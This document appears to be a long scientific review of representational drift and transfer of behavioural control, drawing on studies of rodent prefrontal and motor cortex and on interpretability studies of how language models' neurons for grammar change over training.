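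In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, inactivating the lateral orbitofrontal cortex changed the relative values of the juices and made choices more variable. This does not show which neurons in the area control the choice.

### Stable for seconds

Some studies call value signals "stable" when they mean stable within a single trial. *Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex* (Enel, Wallis and Rich, 2020) examined how the brain keeps an expected value in mind during a wait. Two monkeys saw pictures that predicted one of four amounts of reward, which came about three seconds later, after an unrelated joystick task.

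In both the orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, about three-quarters of the recorded units (signals from one neuron or a few neighboring ones) encoded value at some point during the wait before the reward. But only 7% of orbitofrontal units and 10% of cingulate units did so for more than half of the wait, with different neurons carrying the signal at different moments.

Enel and colleagues trained a decoder on one moment of the wait and tested it on the others. With all the units included, the result was mixed. They then searched for the units and combinations of activity that gave the steadiest signal. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a single decoder worked throughout the wait when it used a group of about 107 of the 798 units. They also searched for the units whose signal changed the most, and a decoder using that group worked only near the moment it was trained on. The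 two groups overlapped no more than expected by chance. The same recordings could therefore support describing the signal as either stable or changing, depending on which units the researchers selected.

In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (2020), Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues also found that value and choice signals in monkeys could be read out separately and were stable for periods within a trial. Stability on this timescale can also depend on cell type. In *Static and dynamic coding in distinct cell types during associative learning* (2023), Ceccarelli, Ferrucci and colleagues recorded from monkeys as they matched pictures to responses. The code stayed steady over about a second in probable pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. In probable interneurons, most of which inhibit their neighbors, it changed from moment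 to moment until the monkeys had learned the matches.

None of this shows whether the codes last for weeks. Suppose that on Monday a neuron fires strongly throughout the wait whenever the monkey expects a large reward, but on Tuesday it does so whenever the monkey expects a small one. A decoder trained on the first second of Monday's trials would work perfectly on the last second of those trials but get Tuesday's trials backward. Conversely, neurons might pass a signal along in a rapid sequence within each trial, and that sequence might stay identical for a year.

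A signal can last three seconds because neurons keep one another active through connections that hardly change in that time. Over weeks, the connections and the neurons' excitability may change, and a three-second recording cannot show how those changes would affect the code. Enel and colleagues also combined units from 44 sessions in two monkeys into one artificial population, so their analysis was not designed to track individual neurons across days.

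### Why do these results differ from the parietal ones?

In the parietal cortex, by contrast, most neurons with strong place tuning changed it within a month. The longest mouse recordings differ from one another in several ways at once:

| Recording | What the mouse did | Cells compared | Time span | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parietal cortex, T-maze | Ran on a ball with its head fixed | Cells identified on the days compared | 3–8 weeks | Large |
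| Medial prefrontal cortex, M-maze | Ran freely | Mainly cells active on all 13 days | 24 days | Small |
| Orbitofrontal cortex, juice choice | Licked a spout with its head fixed | Every cell, for each pair of sessions | Up to 40 weeks | Small |
| Four other cortical areas, figure-8 maze | Walked while attached to a robotic headstage | Cells matched between sessions | 47 days | Large |

The selection of cells probably accounts for only some of the difference. Rule and colleagues also used only neurons identified on all the days when they tested fixed decoders on the parietal data, and the decoders still got worse. Parietal neurons that stay active often change what they respond to, while the prefrontal neurons that stayed active mostly did not.

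Turnover also seems to differ between areas. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, the researchers could track about 100/N percent of cells across N sessions, or about 7% across all 14 sessions in the figure-8 maze. The equivalent figure in the M-maze was 48% over 13 sessions. The gap can't be attributed to the neurons alone, because matching cells may have been harder in the figure-8 experiment, which filmed a much larger area of cortex.

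The depth of the cells might also explain the difference. The M-maze neurons were in layer 5, and the stable neurons in the rat motor cortex were also in a deeper layer. The figure-8 neurons were in layers 2 and 3, where the similarity between sessions declined toward zero with no sign of a lasting stable part. The T-maze experiment used a microscope over a window in the skull, a method that mostly reaches the upper layers. But *Cortex-wide representational drift within different layers*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that activity in both the upper layers and layer 5 reorganized markedly over five days, across 25 cortical areas, while mice kept performing a touch task well. That experiment measured the activity of whole populations rather than tracking single cells, so individual layer 5 neurons could still be steadier. Even so, its results make it unlikely that being in layer 5 is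 enough to prevent drift.

Layers may also differ in what they encode. In a doctoral thesis, *The Encoding of Decision Variables in Orbitofrontal Cortex (OFC) Is Longitudinally Stable*, Zhang (2024) found that the upper layers and layer 5 of the orbitofrontal cortex emphasize different aspects of a choice. If one layer drifted less than another, the reason could be the information it carries rather than its depth.

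There is direct evidence that a signal's stability depends on the type of information it carries. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* trained classifiers on one day's activity and tested them over the next four days. Classifiers that identified the mouse's surroundings or the outcome of a trial lost less accuracy than those that identified its movement choice, though all used activity from the same brain area. This fits the stable reward signals in the orbitofrontal cortex. The type of information does not explain the contrast between the T-maze and the M-maze, because researchers decoded a mouse's position and its left-right choice in both.

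The two mazes gave the mice different sensory input, though. A freely running mouse gets smells, touch and a sense of its own movement that agree with what it sees, unlike a mouse on a ball in front of a screen. Richer and more consistent input might keep a neural code more stable. Place cells are evidence against this as a general rule, since they drift both on real tracks and in virtual reality.

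The areas may also differ in stability because they have different functions. The hippocampus is the main source of spatial information for the medial prefrontal cortex, and most hippocampal place cells drift. The M-maze researchers suggest that the prefrontal cortex either converts this changing input into a stable code or relies on steadier inputs, such as the minority of place cells that keep their tuning. A stable core of neurons could then drive a well-practiced response efficiently. Stability may also depend on where a neuron sends its signals. *Projection-specific Routing of Odor Information in the Olfactory Cortex* followed 87 neurons over three sessions in mice that were learning which odors to respond to. Cells that projected to the medial prefrontal cortex had a more stable code for whether an odor was good or bad than cells that projected back to the olfactory bulb. The recordings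 covered only this learning period, so they can't show whether the difference lasts.

The most plausible explanation is a real difference between the areas, mainly because cell selection cannot account for the parietal drift and the orbitofrontal recordings lasted so long. To test this properly, researchers would need to image parietal and prefrontal neurons in the same layer of the same mice during one task, and apply the same rule for including cells. They would also need to vary what the neurons encode while following the same cells. *Behavioral perturbations of tuning dynamics in rat orbitofrontal cortex* (Knoll, 2026) describes an experiment of this second kind, in which electrodes stay in place over consecutive sessions while each rat performs one of two tasks that define value differently.

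## Can control pass to another circuit while behavior stays the same?

Control of a practiced behavior can pass from one part of the brain to another with little visible change in the behavior. For example, mice need their motor cortex to press a joystick in the first week of training, but after two months they can press it normally with that area switched off. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex can show that a goal or value signal lasted for weeks, but they can't show that the animal's choices still depended on it, because control may have moved elsewhere.

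### Decoding, use and control

It is one thing to find a signal in the brain, another to show that the brain uses it, and another again to show that behavior depends on it at a particular time. Each claim needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Supporting experiment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons carry information about a goal | Record them and fit a decoder | Whether any other part of the brain reads this activity |
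| The brain uses the neurons | Silence or stimulate them and see whether behavior changes | Whether behavior will still depend on them later |
| Behavior depends on the neurons now | Repeat the silencing at the later date | Whether they drive the behavior or only allow another circuit to drive it |

Recordings alone may not show what a brain region does. Burgos-Robles, Bravo-Rivera and Quirk (2013), in *Prelimbic and Infralimbic Neurons Signal Distinct Aspects of Appetitive Instrumental Behavior*, recorded from two parts of the rat medial prefrontal cortex, the prelimbic cortex and the infralimbic cortex just below it, as rats pressed a lever for sucrose pellets. In each region, about a quarter of the neurons became more active when a press earned a pellet but not when it earned nothing. Of these neurons, most in the prelimbic cortex responded briefly as the pellet arrived, while most in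 the infralimbic cortex responded later and for longer, as the rat collected it. A decoder could probably detect reward from either region's activity, yet damage to the two regions can change why a rat presses in opposite ways.

Silencing experiments can also be misleading. If the behavior survives, another circuit may have taken over within moments, so the silenced neurons could still have been contributing beforehand. If the behavior fails, the silencing may have disturbed a second region that was producing it.

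### Does the rat still want the food?

A rat that gets sucrose for pressing a lever may press because it wants the sucrose, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. Psychologists call the first behavior goal-directed and the second a habit. The two look the same as long as the rat wants sucrose.

*Outcome devaluation* distinguishes goal-directed actions from habits. The experimenter makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness, and then offers the lever again. A goal-directed rat presses less, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing. The lever delivers no food during this test, because otherwise the rat could taste the unwanted food and learn on the spot that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

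The best-known experiment of this kind on the prefrontal cortex dates from 2003. Before training, the researchers destroyed the prelimbic cortex in one group of rats (10 in the analysis) and the infralimbic cortex in another (7), and gave a third group (10) surgery without the damage. Each rat learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution, in two chambers that were easy to tell apart. It trained for up to 20 sessions and about 500 rewards with one lever, but for at most five sessions and 50 rewards with the other.

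The rats next ate one of the two foods freely for an hour, then spent 15 minutes with each lever, without rewards. Two days later, they repeated the test after eating the other food. The test measured whether rats pressed a lever less after filling up on the food it used to deliver.

| Group | Lever with short training | Lever with long training |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Pressed less | No difference |
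| Prelimbic damage | No difference | No difference |
| Infralimbic damage | Pressed less | Pressed less |

In undamaged rats, long training turned a goal-directed action into a habit. Rats without a prelimbic cortex acted out of habit from the start, and rats without an infralimbic cortex never formed the habit.

This was not visible in ordinary training sessions. On the lever with long training, the three groups had been pressing 15.0, 15.3 and 14.1 times a minute. Rats pressed the lever with short training more slowly, about 8 times a minute, but fast pressing was not necessarily habitual. The rats with infralimbic damage pressed as fast as the others, and they stopped when the food lost its value.

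The devaluation had worked in every group. When the researchers offered both foods after the test, the rats rejected the one they had filled up on. They also checked the food tray less often during the test, even in the chamber where undamaged rats pressed the lever out of habit. Those rats' brains must have contained the information that the food was no longer attractive. A decoder might have recovered this value correctly, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the value controlled the lever presses.

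The researchers suggested that the infralimbic cortex lets habits stored deeper in the brain override goal-directed actions, rather than storing habits itself. The dorsolateral striatum is the most likely store. *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation* (Yin, Knowlton and Balleine, 2004) tested its role. Rats pressed a lever for sucrose on a schedule known to produce habits. The team then made the sucrose unattractive by following it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Undamaged rats drank less sucrose but kept pressing the lever for it. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum also drank less, and they stopped pressing. In a second experiment, damage to the neighboring dorsomedial striatum did not have this effect. Yin and colleagues conclude that control returns to the goal-directed system when the habit system fails.

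### Needed for learning a goal, but not for pursuing it

The 2003 experiment damaged the prelimbic cortex before training, so it could not show when the region matters. In *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) instead inactivated the region temporarily. Rats later ignored the change in the food's value if the region had been inactivated throughout training, but adjusted normally if it was inactivated only during the test. In separate experiments, permanent damage to the medial prefrontal cortex also made rats insensitive to devaluation when it came before training, but not when it came after initial training.

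The rats in these tests were still pursuing a goal, but they no longer needed the region that had let them learn it. Outcome devaluation would not detect this change, because it tests what kind of control the animal is using, not which circuit provides it. A goal signal in the prelimbic cortex could in principle remain stable for weeks after pressing stops depending on it.

The dorsomedial striatum is a good candidate for the region that controls behavior after training. Rats need it both to learn goal-directed actions and to perform them. It receives input from the amygdala, which is important for learning about rewards. When researchers disrupted this pathway just before testing, rats no longer reduced the particular action whose reward had lost its value. But the striatum may have been essential all along, so these results do not prove that control passed to it from the prelimbic cortex.

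A decoder could also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that a region no longer matters when it still does. Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, trained mice on two reward schedules, one that promotes goal-directed pressing and one that promotes habits. Activity in the infralimbic cortex reflected the outcome of a press while the mice were goal-directed, but not when they acted from habit. When the team silenced the region at the moment of each habitual press, the mice became sensitive again to whether pressing still earned a reward. The region was therefore helping to maintain the habit even though it no longer carried the outcome signal.

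Infralimbic cortex can also support goal-directed control. In *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior’s Status*, animals learned a response that was goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another, and inactivating the region turned the goal-directed action into a habit. The 2003 results would predict the opposite. The region may help select whichever kind of control suits the circumstances. Sharpe and Killcross (2018) point out in *Modulation of Attention and Action in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* that theories of the medial prefrontal cortex differ between experiments that use rewards and those that use threats.

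Control can also change from one setting to another. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, mice trained on a different schedule in each of two settings pressed a lever less for a devalued food in one setting but not in the other. Mice with damage to the premotor cortex pressed from habit in both. An undamaged mouse could therefore have seemed goal-directed or habitual on the same day, depending on the setting.

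### How reliable is the shift to habit?

Long training does not always produce a habit, even in rats. Some earlier experiments found that extra training had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation. One explanation is that those rats worked for several rewards with several levers in the same place, which kept them attentive to what each action earned. The 2003 experiment avoided this by using a separate chamber for each lever. Its evidence that training made a difference was still modest, because the key comparison used ten undamaged rats and barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

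Overtraining has produced habits even less reliably in people. In several experiments, volunteers given days of extra practice adjusted to a devalued outcome as readily as before. Defenders of the habit account reply that people can override a habit when they have time to think, and that habitual errors do appear when people have to respond very quickly. If so, a slow test would miss real habits. But this reply also makes the account harder to refute, because a negative result can always be attributed to too much thinking time.

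Some evidence from people supports the other half of this account, that goal-directed choice depends on the prefrontal cortex. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) describes a study of six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These patients had more trouble adjusting their behavior when a goal changed than healthy people or patients with temporal lobe damage did. Because the damage was lasting, the study cannot show whether the region is needed while a person learns about a goal or while they act on it.

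The rat results may also apply only to certain tasks. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats with prelimbic or infralimbic damage learned a sequence of actions as well as undamaged rats did. This is consistent with the experiments on simple lever pressing, where damaged rats also learned to press normally. The damage changed what the pressing depended on, an effect that shows only when the reward changes.

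### Skills that outlive the need for a region

Motor skills provide stronger evidence that a region can be essential for learning and unnecessary afterwards. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats on the same timed double lever press used in the recordings of stable motor cortex neurons. They then destroyed the motor cortex. On the first day of further training, each rat performed its own learned sequence of movements just as before. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never learned such a sequence. That comparison included 15 intact rats and 11 with damage (Olveczky, 2015).

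The motor cortex seems to help a deeper circuit learn the task. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, used the same task to look for that circuit. Undamaged rats needed about 19,000 trials to master the task. None of the rats without a dorsolateral striatum mastered it in 30,000 trials, and some still failed after more than 60,000. Rats without a dorsomedial striatum started slowly but caught up.

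The team then blocked the output of the motor cortex neurons that send signals to the dorsolateral striatum. This prevented untrained rats from learning the task, although the method reached only about half of those neurons in the affected areas. It did not affect performance in rats that had already learned the task. Blocking the neurons that send signals to the striatum from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, did disrupt the learned skill. The rats went back to pressing like untrained rats and could not relearn the sequence. The motor cortex apparently guides changes in the striatum, but the skill is not stored in the connections from the motor cortex to the striatum.

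These experiments do not show control moving away from the motor cortex, because the cortex may never have produced the movements. Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues (2019) tested for such a shift more directly in *Disengagement of motor cortex from movement control during long-term learning* by repeating the same silencing at three stages of training. Their mice pressed a joystick into a target zone for water, 100 times a day for 60 days. They reached an expert level after about 23 days and eventually succeeded on about 95% of trials.

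The team used light to silence the motor cortex on both sides of the brain in about 12% of trials, chosen at random. On control days, they shone the light on the metal bar that held the mouse's head, to check whether the flash itself was distracting.

| Stage | Days of training | Effect of silencing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 4–8 | Mice often failed to start, lost their grip or missed the target |
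| Middle | 20–25 | Weaker but still significant: more failures, later starts, slower movements |
| Late | 61–69 | No significant effect on any measure |

In the early stage, the mice succeeded on only about three in ten trials with silencing. By the late stage, they reached the target on almost all of them. Some mice had experienced silencing at an earlier stage and could have learned to cope with it, but the effect also faded in mice without that earlier experience.

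Hwang and colleagues imaged the motor cortex in five mice over the same 60 days. As the mice improved, the population's activity became more similar from trial to trial. Once the mice were experts, it became more variable again, even though their movements stayed consistent. The team proposes that the activity was free to vary once the movement no longer depended on it. They could not rule out that an unmeasured movement had become more variable, but licking, which they measured, had become more regular.

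The handover apparently did not turn the joystick press into a habit. After 60 days, mice given free water for five days stopped performing, and mice that received no reward for 20 trials quickly slowed down. Neither test is as strict as outcome devaluation. Unlimited water removes thirst, which can weaken habits too, and the mice in the other test could learn from each missing reward. Still, the results are a reason not to treat "automatic", "habitual" and "independent of the cortex" as the same thing.

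### When two animals do the same thing with different circuits

Whether a skill becomes independent of the motor cortex depends on what else the animal has to learn. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained rats to press three levers in specific orders. Six rats practiced only one fixed sequence until it was automatic. Seven others practiced a fixed sequence in the same way, but in separate sessions they also pressed the levers in changing orders, following lights or repeating an order from memory.

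Before surgery, the two groups performed the fixed sequence equally well, with similar speed and consistency of movement. The team then destroyed the motor cortex in every rat. Five of the six rats that knew only the fixed sequence recovered their old performance within days. The sixth had been using an unusually contorted posture to reach the levers. In the other group, performance of the fixed sequence fell to around chance and did not recover with further training.

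Mizes and colleagues attribute the difference to how predictable each movement is. If a rat always presses left, then center, then right, the feeling of having just pressed the left lever is enough to prompt a move to the center. The striatum can learn this link because it receives information about the animal's most recent movements. If a light sometimes directs the rat from left to right instead, the previous press no longer determines the next one. The striatum then depends on the motor cortex for the missing information, even when the sequence is the familiar one.

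A simulated network reproduced this. One module represented the motor cortex and received the cues, while the other represented the striatum and did not. When the whole network's action earned a reward, the striatal module strengthened that action, so it learned to copy behavior that the cortical module had at first produced. When the network trained on one fixed sequence, the cortical module contributed less and less to the output, and eventually removing it did little harm. When training mixed both tasks, the cortical module remained essential.

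Some practiced movements still depend on the motor cortex. *Sensorimotor Cortex Commands the Performance of Skilled Movement* (Neuroscience News, 2016) describes mice that stopped abruptly in the middle of a trained task when researchers switched off their motor cortex, and carried on successfully once it was active again. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Sudden silencing can disrupt the areas that normally receive signals from the motor cortex, whereas after permanent damage those areas have time to adjust. But Hwang's team also used sudden silencing and found no effect in the late stage, so the type of movement and the amount of practice must also matter.

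Behavior that seems unchanged after control passes to another circuit may still differ under conditions the experimenter didn't test. In another experiment, rats without a motor cortex crossed an obstacle course as well as undamaged rats did over repeated trials, but they coped clearly worse when the obstacles unexpectedly gave way beneath them.

### Do the original cells still matter?

To study particular cells instead of a whole region, researchers can tag the ones that are active during an experience. Strong activity switches on certain genes in a neuron, and researchers can use the same switch to make the neuron produce a light-sensitive protein. They can later control those cells with light, even if the cells' responses have changed.

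The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* reports that shining light on tagged cells days or weeks after training caused animals to recall the memory without any outside cue. Many neuroscientists took this as evidence that the tagged cells store the memory. This result seems at first to conflict with drift, since many of those cells may no longer respond to the original experience.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a place activates 100 cells when a mouse first learns about it. A month later, the same place activates 15 of them and 85 others. If the original 100 still connect to the newer cells, artificially activating the original group could set off the current pattern and with it the memory. The experiment would show that the original cells can trigger recall, but not that the mouse uses them when it returns to the place. The Transmitter likewise reports that it is unclear whether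 tagged cells hold the information or trigger recall through other cells that do.

Silencing the tagged cells is a better test of whether the animal still relies on them. Researchers have done this in the hippocampus and found weaker recall, so some of the original cells still contributed at the time of the test. In the example, however, silencing all 100 original cells would remove only 15 of the 100 now in use. If the code has drifted this way, the effect should be small, and a large effect would suggest that the 15 remaining cells contribute disproportionately. To interpret the result, the experimenter would need to know how many tagged cells were still active and what happens after silencing 15 active cells that joined later.

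Tagging also acts on entire cells. A neuron takes part in many memories through thousands of synapses, and light activates or silences all of its functions together. If a neuron's original synapses had changed but it still belonged to the memory through new ones, tagging could not reveal the change. Researchers have more precise control over artificial networks, where they can remove only the neurons that used to carry a signal.

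### Telling drift from transfer

Drift changes the code within a population of neurons, while transfer changes which circuit the behavior depends on. Either can happen without the other. In the T-maze experiment, the parietal code drifted, but the task still depended on that region. In the rats' double lever press, the motor cortex code was stable, although other rats could do the task without a motor cortex. Whether a code drifts therefore doesn't prove whether behavior depends on it.

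An experimenter who fits a new decoder every day could miss both drift and a transfer of control to another circuit. The new decoder adapts to any drift, and it can still decode the behavior from a region that no longer contributes to it. The motor cortex, for instance, receives signals from the senses and from other motor areas, so its activity can continue to reflect a movement that another circuit produces.

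A fixed decoder is more sensitive to drift, but it can't detect changes in its null space. Its loss of accuracy may also reflect transfer rather than drift. In the expert mice, motor cortex activity became more variable as movement stopped depending on it, and that alone might have made a fixed decoder less accurate. Transfer could also speed up drift. If errors in behavior normally help to correct a population's code, a population that no longer affects behavior would lose that correction.

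Silencing the original cells and the entire region in separate tests would help show whether control has shifted within the region or moved outside it. If behavior survives the loss of the original cells but not of the region, other cells within the region have probably taken over. If it survives both, control may have passed outside the region. Alternatively, two circuits may each be able to produce the behavior alone, in which case only silencing both together would disrupt it.

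## Do artificial networks drift while their behavior stays the same?

Artificial networks can also drift while their behavior stays the same. In a language model trained on computer code, which neurons responded most to each piece of grammar kept changing until the end of training, long after the model had learned the grammar. Researchers could also test whether the original neurons still mattered, which has rarely been possible in animals.

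A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. A computer calculates the activity of every neuron in the model, so researchers can record all of it exactly. Developers often save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. Each neuron keeps its position from one checkpoint to the next, so researchers can't mistake one neuron for another. They can also give every checkpoint the same text, and changes in gaze, posture or alertness can't explain differences between the recordings. Finally, they can remove any group of neurons and test how the model performs without it.

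### Following 169 pieces of grammar

The most detailed study so far is *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026). It covers 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion adjustable weights, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens of training. Wilam followed 169 constructs of the programming language Python, such as the keyword "for", which starts a loop, and the function "len", which gives the length of a list.

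The first step was to find each construct's *carriers*, the neurons that respond most to it. The method compares two sets of 720 prompts. In one set, the construct does its normal job. In the other, the same token appears in a different role, such as "for" inside a comment. Subtracting a neuron's average activity in the second set from its average in the first removes any response to the token alone. Dividing the result by how much the neuron's activity varies on ordinary code gives its score. A neuron that averages 3 in loops and 1 in comments, and normally varies by 0.5, scores 4. If it normally varied by 10, it would score 0.2. The highest-scoring 5% of the model's 147,456 neurons (7,373) are the construct's carrier set. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes the method in full.

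Carrier sets can differ by chance because they depend on the prompts. To measure this noise, Wilam wrote a second version of each set of prompts, with the same basic patterns but different surrounding code. At any one checkpoint, the carrier sets from the two versions typically overlapped by 84%, compared with 5% for random sets. A difference of about 16% between checkpoints could therefore be noise.

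Wilam measured behavior by the model's *loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is 0 *nats* when p is 1 and about 0.69 nats when p is 0.5. Only 16 of the constructs had positions where the grammar largely determined the next token, as when a colon has to follow the opening of a loop. At these positions, the loss settled within the first 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. Of 24 measurements, 20 stayed flat from then on, four rose and none fell. With the strictest definition of "flat", 14 rose, so the model's predictions may have become slightly worse. Where only one token was possible, the loss was about 0.09 nats, so the model typically gave the right token a probability of around 91%.

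However, the carriers kept changing throughout training for all 169 constructs. Wilam compared checkpoints 20,000–30,000 training steps apart, where each step covers about 4 million tokens. With the noise subtracted, about 40% of the carriers changed over such an interval at 84 billion tokens, and about 30% still did near the end of training.

Wilam had predicted that the carriers would settle. An early analysis seemed to confirm this for 12 constructs, but only because the last checkpoints were closer together, which left less time for change. Wilam tested the corrected analysis by adding artificial settling to the data. The analysis detected abrupt settling more than 99% of the time but missed gradual settling that began at 1 trillion tokens or later, so the carriers could have been slowly approaching a fixed set late in training.

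### Removing the old carriers

A neuron can respond strongly to a construct without affecting what the model does. Wilam therefore removed carrier sets and measured how much more the loss rose than when random sets of the same size were removed. The table gives the median across constructs:

| Carriers removed | Model tested | Extra loss (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs with extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
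| Found at 4.19 billion tokens | Same checkpoint | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| Found at 84 billion tokens | Same checkpoint | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| Found at the end | Same checkpoint | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |
| Found at 84 billion tokens | The final model | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.42 | 10 of 14 |

An extra loss of 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about a third (a factor of e^−0.40). The model seems to have grown more dependent on its current carriers while its behavior stayed the same. Most of the evidence for this growth comes from early in training, because the intervals at 84 billion tokens and at the end overlap almost completely.

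The last row shows a test of whether the old carriers still mattered. By the end of training, only 14% of them were still in the current set. Removing all the old carriers raised the loss slightly more than removing random neurons, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Other neurons had taken over much of the old carriers' role, but probably not all of it. For four of the 14 constructs, removing the old carriers did more harm than removing any of 320 random sets, which would be very unlikely if they were no different from random neurons. The 14% still in use may account for some of that harm. The fall in the old carriers' effect from 0.25 to 0.14 nats is weak evidence of a shift, because it is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. The stronger evidence is that, in the final model, removing the old carriers did 0.28 nats less damage than removing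 the current ones (95% interval 0.11 to 0.77).

Meanwhile, the construct remained easy to detect. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, had a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at each of the three checkpoints where Wilam ran it. The probe's accuracy alone would not have revealed that the neurons had changed. Yet a list of neurons saved at 84 billion tokens for controlling the behavior later would have contained mostly the wrong ones.

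These results come from one training run of one model, and they concern grammar rather than goals. The keyword "for" is visible in the text, and simple rules determine much of what follows it. A goal would have to combine more information and influence many kinds of output. This experiment doesn't show whether that would make the neurons representing it more or less stable.

### What keeps the carriers moving?

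Of the theories of drift, Wilam's data best fit the solution manifold, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behavior. About 57% of the carriers that left a construct's set later returned to it, while only 17% of similar neurons outside the set at the same time later joined it. Half of the absences lasted 10,000 steps or less. But the set as a whole never returned to an earlier membership. Each construct seems to have a large pool of suitable neurons, and the ones that respond most strongly change over time.

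Place cells in the hippocampus drop out and return, possibly because their excitability changes. Neurons in the model do the same even though training is the only source of change, so this pattern alone is not evidence of fluctuating excitability.

The weights in the one layer that Wilam measured also moved less than they would have if each training step were independent. If each step moved a weight by about 0.0003 in an independent direction, 25,000 steps would typically move it by 0.0003 × √25,000, or about 0.047. The actual movement was about 65% of the distance predicted this way early in training and 30% late in training. Successive steps increasingly canceled each other out, as if the weights were wandering in a shrinking region. Wilam leaves the cause open, but robustness to noise could be part of it. Braun and colleagues showed that networks whose output is robust to noise in their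 weights have less freedom in their internal representations.

Random movement along the manifold cannot explain everything about OpenCoder's drift. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model, drift is steady when the learning rate is constant, and responses to frequent inputs drift more slowly. OpenCoder's learning rate was constant, yet its drift kept slowing down, and the carriers of common constructs changed as fast as those of rare ones. Training noise may still have driven the drift, because Pashakhanloo and Koulakov derived their predictions for a much simpler network that learned a single task.

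New learning could also have caused the old carriers to be replaced, since the model was still improving on the rest of its training text. Carriers changed slightly faster when other constructs' sets were growing, but the correlation was only 0.09. Neurons that belonged to many sets changed least, whereas they should have changed most if constructs were competing for neurons.

Wilam proposes training the same model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. If noisy updates drive the drift, it should slow as the rate falls. The carriers of all 169 constructs changed more slowly in a separate branch of OpenCoder's training where the rate fell, but the mix of training data changed at the same time.

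### Neurons, attention heads and learned features

Other researchers have found much more persistence in language models, often because they followed something other than a large set of responsive neurons. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how models choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". They used one training run of Pythia-1B and ten of the smaller Pythia-410M. All the models learned agreement within the first 2% of training. Accuracy in Pythia-1B then fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, so its behavior was only roughly stable.

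Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons active at the subject by their estimated effect on the verb, then looked for the smallest group that controlled at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Replacing the group's activity with its average had to remove at least half of that preference. Swapping in its activity from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse, had to move the preference at least halfway toward the other form. In Pythia-1B, this took 42 neurons at training step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 18 of them were still in the group when training ended at step 143,000.

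The components that carried the information onward were less stable. An *attention head* copies information from one position in a text to another, here from the subject to the place where the verb belongs. Two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B did most of this copying at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 was the most important. Most of the leading neurons gradually switched to sending signals through the new head or receiving signals from it. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. A head that controlled agreement early in training could therefore be a poor target for controlling it later, even though many of the neurons that supplied the head with information were still in use.

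This is compatible with Wilam's results. Wilam selected thousands of neurons by how strongly they responded, while Yao and colleagues selected a few dozen by their effect on the output, so a small, lasting core could exist inside a large set that keeps changing. Such a core might also explain why removing OpenCoder's old carriers was still unusually harmful for some constructs.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Some heads attend to the correct name and copy it, while others make the wrong name less likely. Different heads performed these functions at different points in training, but the model's overall method stayed the same.

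Results also look more stable when researchers follow larger components. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) studied how Pythia-1B represents the role a noun plays in an event, such as location or tool. They counted the set of most important components as settled once its overlap between checkpoints stayed at 0.6 or higher. Overlap is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of 20 that share 15 have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.6. For the four roles they report in most detail, the sets settled between steps 128 and 50,000, while the connections between components kept changing until the end of training.

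But each component in that study was a whole attention head or a whole layer of neurons. A layer in Pythia-1B contains 8,192 neurons, and all of them could change roles while the layer stayed on the list.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, did follow single neurons. Without training a probe, they looked for "universal" neurons, whose activity closely matched that of a neuron in another, independently trained copy of the same small model. About 5% of neurons qualified, and more than 80% of those still qualified at later checkpoints. Removing the universal neurons disrupted the model's predictions far more than removing the others. But the test selects for neurons that encode something every copy learns, which favors a finding of stability, much as limiting an analysis to cells active every day does. It also requires only that a neuron have some match, so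 a neuron whose response changed could still qualify if it now matched a different neuron in the other copy.

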